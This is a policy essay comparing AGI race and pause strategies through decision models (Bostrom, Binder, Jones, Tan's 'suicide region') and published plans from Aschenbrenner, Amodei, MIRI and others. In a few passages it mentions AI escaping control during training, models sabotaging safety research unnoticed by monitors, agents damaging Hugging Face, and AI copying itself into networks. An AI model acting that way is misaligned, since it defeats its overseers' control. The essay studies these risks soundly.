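Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

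Bostrom's analysis doesn't support racing against a rival, because its calculations don't include one. Bostrom favors a leader using its lead to pause, but acknowledges that current leads are only a few months, too short for many of the pauses he recommends. He also assumes that the danger comes when people launch the system, but an AI might escape earlier, during training. In Gan's model, hazard builds up while developers are still making AI more capable, and pausing early is usually at least as good as pausing late.

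Readers also objected to the paper's ethics. One of them, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the interests of existing people the whole of ethics, and that it is useful to work out one part at a time.

His arithmetic also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die. If long lives could justify the gamble, they could also justify killing 97% of humanity to give everyone else 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. A defender could answer that everyone faces the same risk in the gamble, but that answer relies on fairness, which the calculation leaves out.

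### What changes if future generations count?

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. If their lives count, a delay does much less harm than extinction, because ordinary deaths during the delay do not end humanity. The main danger of waiting is then that something else, such as a pandemic or a war, destroys humanity first.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculates the best time to launch superintelligence under this view. Humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work would raise its chance of surviving the launch by more than other dangers would lower its chance of surviving the year. If those dangers amount to *b* per year and superintelligence would remove them, the acceptable risk at launch is *b*/(*b* + *r*).

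Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. If the risk from the other dangers is 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure), humanity should wait 29 years, until the risk from AI is 0.9%. If it is 0.5% a year, humanity should wait 14 years and accept a risk from AI of 4.5%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's method gave a wait of eight months and a risk of 19%.

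Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also implies that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than humanity should. So an old leader who cares mainly about living longer may want to launch when the risk is still far too high for future generations.

### How much does risk aversion matter?

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In the simplest case, society can stop using it at any time, and growth and risk then both end. Write *g* for the yearly growth, δ for the yearly risk, and *v* for what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. It pays to continue as long as

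*g*/δ > *v*.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is also how economists measure risk aversion. For example, if AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, and *v* starts at 6, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

| What a doubling of consumption is worth | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
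|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, *g*/δ would be 5, and neither society should use AI at all.

Society can accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, so a risk-averse society won't risk many lives for more of it. But when AI can save lives, society weighs lives lost against lives saved, and risk aversion about money matters less. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the safety progress that a pause might bring. In August 2025, Houlden found an error in the code that calculated the best pause length and reported that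 pausing was in fact optimal for some inputs.

Risk aversion about length of life changes Bostrom's answer much less. He assumes that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, at a rate typical of health studies. With that rate and no discount for the distant future, the 97% limit for launching now rather than never falls to about 93%. The large difference between Bostrom's results and those of people who would wait decades comes mainly from whose lives they count.

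### When is it worth waiting to learn more?

A country can also wait and learn more before deciding. In the invented example where *R* is 30 and *H* is 10, suppose there is a 20% chance that racing is the mistake. Racing then has an expected harm of 20% × 30, or 6, and holding back for good has an expected harm of 80% × 10, or 8, so racing is better. But suppose a year of research would reveal for certain which is the mistake, and the only harm from waiting would be 2 points of delayed benefits if racing turned out to be right. The expected harm of waiting would then be only 80% × 2, or 1.6.

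Waiting could be worthwhile even if the research were unreliable. If it revealed the danger only half the time and never raised a false alarm, the country would still race in half the cases where it shouldn't. That would add 3 points of harm, for a total of 4.6, which is less than 6.

Bostrom adds similar testing to his model. Developers start out thinking the risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and a second to about 12%, even before any safety improvements. Developers can use these tests to detect a terrible system, but can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15% to 12%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years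 to 4.2, because developers no longer hold back systems that keep passing. Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Competition can make waiting more harmful than racing. Suppose the same year of research gave a rival a 20% chance of reaching a dominant position. The harm from waiting when racing was right would rise from 2 to 10, and the expected harm of waiting would rise from 1.6 to 8. Racing at once, with an expected harm of 6, would again be better, even though the research would be just as informative.

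### The "suicide region"

Tan's model, first published in December 2025, takes this problem to its extreme. Two players each decide when to launch AGI. Launching costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the player who launched it gets *V* while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

- **Leader:** π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
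- **Follower:** −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, but a launch has a positive expected payoff only if π*V* is greater than *I* + (1 − π)*D*. In what Tan calls the suicide region, π*V* falls between these two thresholds, and players launch even though they expect to lose by it.

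For example, suppose π is 80%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. A player would rather lead than follow once *V* exceeds 12.5, but a launch isn't worth the risk until *V* exceeds 37.5. If *V* is 25, the leader can expect −10 and the follower −20, so both hurry to launch even though they can expect to end up worse off. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the 37.5 threshold would rise to 62.5, while the 12.5 threshold would stay the same. The greater danger wouldn't make anyone launch sooner, but more of the launches would have an expected loss.

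Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinced everyone of the danger, would not slow the race by itself. It might even speed up the race if each player thought it was the more careful one, though they couldn't both be right. A player who believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% has another reason to launch first, worth 10 points in this example. That offsets the entire downside of launching, so the player would launch even if the prize were almost worthless.

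The cancellation assumes that the rival will launch, because the follower's −20 is what a player gets if it waits and its rival launches. If neither launches, both get 0, which is better than the leader's −10. So restraint is still the best reply to restraint, and the game is a stag hunt. If both players are equally likely to end up as the leader when both try to launch, waiting is better for a player who thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above one in three. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, that threshold falls to one in seven.

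A warning shot could therefore help if it made each side more confident that the other would stop. Tan intends the model for a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will continue. The model explains well why frightened rivals might keep racing, but it can't show that they have no alternative.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If a treaty guaranteed the follower 40% of the gains in this example, players would not rush to launch until *V* reached 62.5, when a launch would be worth the risk to both of them. Another option is to make developers deposit money that they lose if they launch without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to have the same effect. Nobody could deposit twice the damage from a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still discourage some launches.

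Inspections could restore the value of waiting by showing a leader that its rival won't be ready for a long time. But Tan warns that they could have the opposite effect late in the race, because a follower that learned the leader was about to launch might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

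## Which premises do the main published strategies rest on?

Several authors have already made this choice in print, with the same gaps in their knowledge. Eight published strategies cover most of the range:

- **Situational Awareness.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series of 2024 urges the United States to lock down its AI laboratories, build AGI in a government-led project and reach superintelligence before China.
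- **Pacing the frontier.** In September 2026, Amodei asked companies in democracies to slow down together, while their governments hold China back.
- **Plan A.** The AI Futures Project recommends a US-Chinese agreement that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
- **An international halt.** Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely.
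- **Superintelligence Strategy.** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) want states to deter any bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it.
- **AGI Rideout.** Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would prepare the United States to withstand the arrival of AGI without trying to win the race or slow it.
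- **US dominance.** Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee in June that America must win the AI race, chiefly by denying China chips. He is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization.
- **AI as Normal Technology.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in this 2025 essay that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did.

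In the table, "not needed" means that the recommendation would be the same whatever the answer.

| Strategy | Timeline | Alignment difficulty | Lead | First-mover advantage | Offense-defense balance | Reciprocity | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | AGI around 2027 | Unsolved but solvable, given some margin | Provides that margin | Decisive | Superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents | China will race | Breakout is too easy |
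| Pacing the frontier | A catastrophic swarm is possible in 6–12 months | An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Limits how far democracies can slow down | A Chinese lead would allow military domination | Favors the leader, for example through drones | Worth seeking, but hard to get | Evaluators inside companies; difficult between countries |
| Plan A | Superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act | No default path is safe | Given up for joint control of chips | Decisive if a secret project succeeds | Keeps computers within a rival's reach | Possible through a deal | Good enough to make cheating a bad bet |
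| International halt | No fixed date | Beyond present methods | Not needed | Worth little if nobody can control the AI | Not needed | Possible without trust | Sufficient today, weaker later |
| Superintelligence Strategy | No fixed date | A rushed project could lose control | A bid for dominance invites sabotage | Decisive | Data centers are easier to disable than to protect | Threats take its place | Spies must recognize a bid for dominance |
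| AGI Rideout | Any | Not stated in its summary | Not the aim | Belief in it drives a dangerous race | Preparation can strengthen defense | Not needed | Not needed |
| US dominance | Not stated | Not stated | Large in computing power, but at risk | High economic, military and political stakes | Countries need to master both | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI as Normal Technology | Decades for the main effects | Ordinary controls are enough | Not needed | No sudden leap; military AI left out | Defenders can use AI too | Not needed | Nobody can reliably limit who has AI |

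The timeline column is a poor predictor of the recommendations. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect much the same future but recommend opposite policies. Feith gives no date for AGI, so his case for winning can't rest on a short timeline.

### How much time could Amodei's plan gain?

Letting in outside evaluators, which Anthropic has promised to do, is the only part of Amodei's plan that a company can carry out alone. The evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees and would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Without evaluators, no company could be sure that its competitors were keeping a promise to slow down, though the evaluators themselves don't slow anyone down.

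Companies in democracies would make those promises by agreeing on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. He considers a global agreement much harder, according to Exame.

He hopes all this would gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

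In his November essay, Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the law he now proposes would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace the frontier more generally. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

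But Amodei also argues in the September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, according to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*. Most measurements put that lead at four to eight months. Under this rule, a slowdown by the democracies alone would fall at least four months short of the one extra year Amodei hopes for, and at least 16 months short of two.

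He wants to make up the difference with a lead that is "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. But he expects his chip controls and measures against distillation to widen the lead over three to five years, while the swarm attack he fears could come within 6 to 12 months, so most of the extra lead would come after the danger it is meant to counter.

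His ceiling may be too strict, however, because a rival that copies the leader also slows down when the leader does. Take the earlier example in which the United States is six months ahead and both countries advance at the same constant speed. Suppose the United States needs another 18 months to reach AGI. At half speed it would need 36 months, a delay of a year and a half. Who finishes first then depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying American work:

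| Share of China's progress that comes from copying | Who finishes first if the United States works at half speed |
|---|---|
| 0% | China, by 12 months |
| 50% | The United States, by less than a month |
| 80% | The United States, by about 7 months |

Amodei's ceiling is correct for a rival that does all its own research. Against a rival that mostly copies, a six-month lead could be enough for the delay he wants, even without tighter controls. Nobody has measured how much China copies. If a government assumed that China mostly copies (the last row of the table) and China was actually doing all its own research (the first row), that government would lose the race by a year.

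Under Amodei's ceiling, the democracies could not slow down by themselves at all if Chinese companies caught up, no matter how dangerous the democracies' own models had become. Pacing would then require an agreement with Beijing.

### Does holding China back make an agreement less likely?

In a single essay, Amodei asks Washington to contain Beijing and Beijing to cooperate. A Global Times editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The timing was also bad, because days earlier three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, and China's Commerce Ministry had replied that the United States wanted a monopoly on AI.

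Bauschard worries that a very large American lead would make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, the policy meant to make a slowdown safe could start a war.

Even so, the pairing might help. Tighter controls would lower China's chance of winning a race, and RAND's single-decision model can show how that changes the trust an agreement needs. Suppose that finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second, and that each country suffers a harm of 3 if either one races. The other numbers are also invented:

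| | Before tighter controls | After tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's chance of finishing first if both countries make the same choice | 15% | 10% |
| Its chance if only China races | 50% | 30% |
| Its chance if only the United States races | 5% | 5% |
| Confidence in American restraint that China needs before it should hold back | 80% | 22% |

Before the controls, racing against a restrained United States raises China's chance of finishing first by 35 percentage points. That increase is worth 2.8, almost as much as the harm of 3, so China needs to be very sure of American restraint before it decides not to race. After the controls, the increase is worth only 1.6.

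So the controls reduce how much trust an agreement needs, but they probably also reduce how much trust there is. If China's confidence fell from 60% to 40%, the pairing would still have made restraint more attractive in this example. If it fell to 10%, the critics would be right. The angry reactions in September show that confidence is low, but not whether it is closer to 40% or 10%. Washington could test this better by offering to relax some controls in return for verified limits on training. If Beijing refused even that, the pairing would probably not be the main obstacle.

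Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating the same AI as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks too, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it avoided them. His argument doesn't require both dangers to be real at once, but the more likely AI is to escape control, the less likely it is that Chinese military dominance will matter.

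### Why Feith and Amodei want the same chip laws

In November, Amodei backed three bills that Feith had recommended to the Senate in June: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The MATCH Act is meant to keep chipmaking equipment from China and pressures Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. The AI Overwatch Act would limit exports of the most capable chips, and the Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to add features that detect smuggling.

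Amodei fears a catastrophe within a year, while Feith names no date. They can still support the same laws because both think a Chinese lead would be very harmful. That belief doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Amodei writes that he agrees with Bessent about the danger.

Feith and Amodei differ in how they treat alignment difficulty. Feith wants America to "innovate aggressively at home" and doesn't discuss whether companies can control what they build. He calls Anthropic's Mythos model a warning of how powerful AI hacking may become, but treats this as a reason to keep such models from China rather than to build them more slowly. A senator could accept everything in Feith's testimony and still vote for Amodei's speed limit. To reject the limit, the senator would also have to believe that alignment is easy or that the delay would shrink the lead too much.

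Feith's reasons for wanting to win also have little to do with being first to AGI. He fears that governments will combine voice recordings, location data, purchases and medical records to track and coerce individuals, and that Beijing will export such systems. This is a contest over whose technology spreads, and it could last for decades. Bessent makes a much stronger claim. According to Bloomberg, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and indicated that even the large American defense budget would not protect the country. Anthropic's position in its 2028 scenarios is closer to Feith's.

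Feith considers computing power the decisive advantage. He reports that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei will probably produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But he cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

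This suggests that enforcing existing rules could achieve a lot but may have only a modest effect on the race. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, China's own research would slow by 18% after losing a third of its chips. In Gan's main example, that would lengthen the catch-up time by about a month. Stopping the smuggling for several years would have a larger effect because the missing chips would add up.

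Feith answers the objection that export controls push China to make its own chips by noting that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars, where it faced no comparable controls. Those cases show that Beijing pursues self-reliance even without such controls, but controls may still make it try harder. China can also retaliate. Feith himself reports that Washington shelved a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened retaliation, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV, warns that Beijing can restrict rare earth exports and that American data centers depend on Chinese components.

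Feith's strategy would be much weaker if Chinese models kept pace despite the compute gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro is some evidence that they can, since it matched GPT-5 with an estimated seventh of the training compute, though it came eight months later. Evidence that American companies could not control their own systems would weaken the strategy more, because Feith has no argument for speed in that situation.

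### Same forecast, opposite policies

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect superintelligence by about 2030 unless governments act. Both expect AI to speed up its own development and think superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner also accepts that nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and that a rapid intelligence explosion could go badly wrong.

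Aschenbrenner is more optimistic than the AI Futures Project about solving the problem in time. He thinks researchers can manage it if the United States has some margin, and that a lead of a year or two would be far safer than a month or two. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that none of the default paths to superintelligence is safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he expects a race to cause problems ranging from mass unemployment to a third world war and AI that nobody can control.

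They disagree about verification as well as alignment difficulty. Aschenbrenner thinks breakout from a treaty would be too easy. The AI Futures Project gives a secret project under Plan A less than a 10% chance of success, and concludes that cheating would not be worth trying. Even someone who shared Kokotajlo's fears about alignment might prefer Aschenbrenner's project if they thought any treaty would fail, because an American government with a lead could at least slow down at the end.

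With the payoffs in Gan's example, a country gains by cheating only if its chance of success exceeds 68%. The true chance could therefore be several times higher than the estimated 10% without making cheating worthwhile, unless a government valued domination much more than Gan assumes.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China's goal might be to slow America, in which case signing the deal and running a secret project would benefit China whatever happened. That goal would give China a good reason to sign but a weaker one to cheat, because China would also get the American slowdown by complying and could lose it if inspectors found the secret project.

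Aschenbrenner should reconsider if inspectors could reliably find hidden chips and forbidden training in realistic trials against a capable team trying to deceive them, or if alignment turned out to need more time than any plausible lead would provide. The AI Futures Project should reconsider if inspectors failed such trials, or if training methods improved so much that a small hidden stock of chips could produce superintelligence within a year or two.

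Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Aschenbrenner about what a country would gain by building superintelligence first, but not about whether America could do it. They expect rivals to sabotage a project that came close, so they warn against a national crash program. The disagreement depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If a country learned to hide or protect its largest data centers, the threat of sabotage would no longer deter it, and Aschenbrenner's project would look more practical. He would have to explain how that project could survive if a state disrupted a large, well-guarded training run.

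### A slow climb or a halt?

Plan A and MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, both depend on an agreement between the United States and China, with inspectors who track chips. Plan A lets companies keep training stronger models for years. MIRI's proposal would stop this much earlier, but people could keep using existing models that are safe.

Their draft agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2022. It also requires owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. An unregistered group of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, since each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that.

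Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would last until development could proceed without the risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse, with no set end date. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

MIRI's case for a halt doesn't depend on a short timeline either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it's hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive but easy to predict that, with present methods, it would kill everyone. Someone who believed this should want a halt whether they expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2045. The date matters mainly because a halt gets harder to enforce as technology improves.

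The choice between Plan A and the halt depends on whether people can safely use expert-level AI to align its successors. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents reduced ten known failures in a small model, is modest evidence for Plan A. It provides little evidence about unnoticed failures, which are MIRI's main worry. MIRI should change its position if researchers could repeatedly predict how a stronger model would behave before training it, including in situations where it could gain by deceiving them. The AI Futures Project should move toward a halt if advanced models sabotaged safety research in ways that monitors missed.

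Amodei disagrees with MIRI about the same premise, but by much more. He thinks a year or two of careful work could greatly reduce the risk, and he opposes a halt. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe that good operational practice and moderate caution are enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set an example for others. Mowshowitz considers the example woefully inadequate. His remark about motive is a reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the answer, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. Embedded evaluators could provide that evidence. If they found that serious failures kept appearing faster than companies could fix them, even after a slowdown, Amodei would have to ask for much more than two years.

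### Different forecasts, the same emphasis on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. Each stage takes longer than the one before. For example, a hospital has to test a new model, train its staff and change its procedures before patients benefit. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if research moves fast.

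"AI as Normal Technology" argues that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. It focuses instead on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argues that people can decide how much of it to give an AI system. It predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI. It treats catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and argues that companies can manage ordinary accidents with audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

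"AI as Normal Technology" opposes a halt mainly because it could make things worse if the paper is right about AI. A policy that keeps AI in a few hands, for fear of superintelligence, would also create single points of failure and reduce competition. The paper favors resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb shocks. For example, it favors improving email filters over relying on a model to refuse to write a fraudulent message, since the request often doesn't reveal what the message is for.

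Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first, but for a different reason. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make America's AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons, an approach inspired by how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. They want this policy to work whatever course AGI takes, so it doesn't depend on Narayanan and Kapoor's long timeline.

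Neither pair's strategy requires China to reciprocate or admit inspectors, so resilience is the easiest of these policies to begin. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to abandon their forecast if AI transformed whole industries within two or three years, but that would not undermine Frelinger and Mueller's strategy. Their strategy would fail if AI produced an attack that no preparation could withstand, even if that happened in 2050.

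Faster research alone doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They could accept the speedup Amodei describes and still expect adoption to be slow. The attack on Hugging Face is harder for them to answer, because the damage OpenAI's agents did there didn't depend on any business adopting AI. They could treat it as a security failure that better controls would have prevented, but that answer would be less convincing if such attacks continued after companies adopted those controls.

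The essay also does little to address a government's fear of coming second, since Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI. Frelinger and Mueller address that fear, but the published summary of their paper deals with conflict between states and doesn't mention AI that escapes control. Defenses against Chinese missiles, drones and hackers would only partly protect against an American system that had already copied itself into American networks.

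Timelines matter for resilience because replacing old software in hospitals, protecting power grids and stockpiling medical equipment all take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast leaves enough time for this work, but Amodei's leaves at most a year before the first danger he describes. A government that shares his forecast would need either a slowdown or a much shorter list of things to protect.
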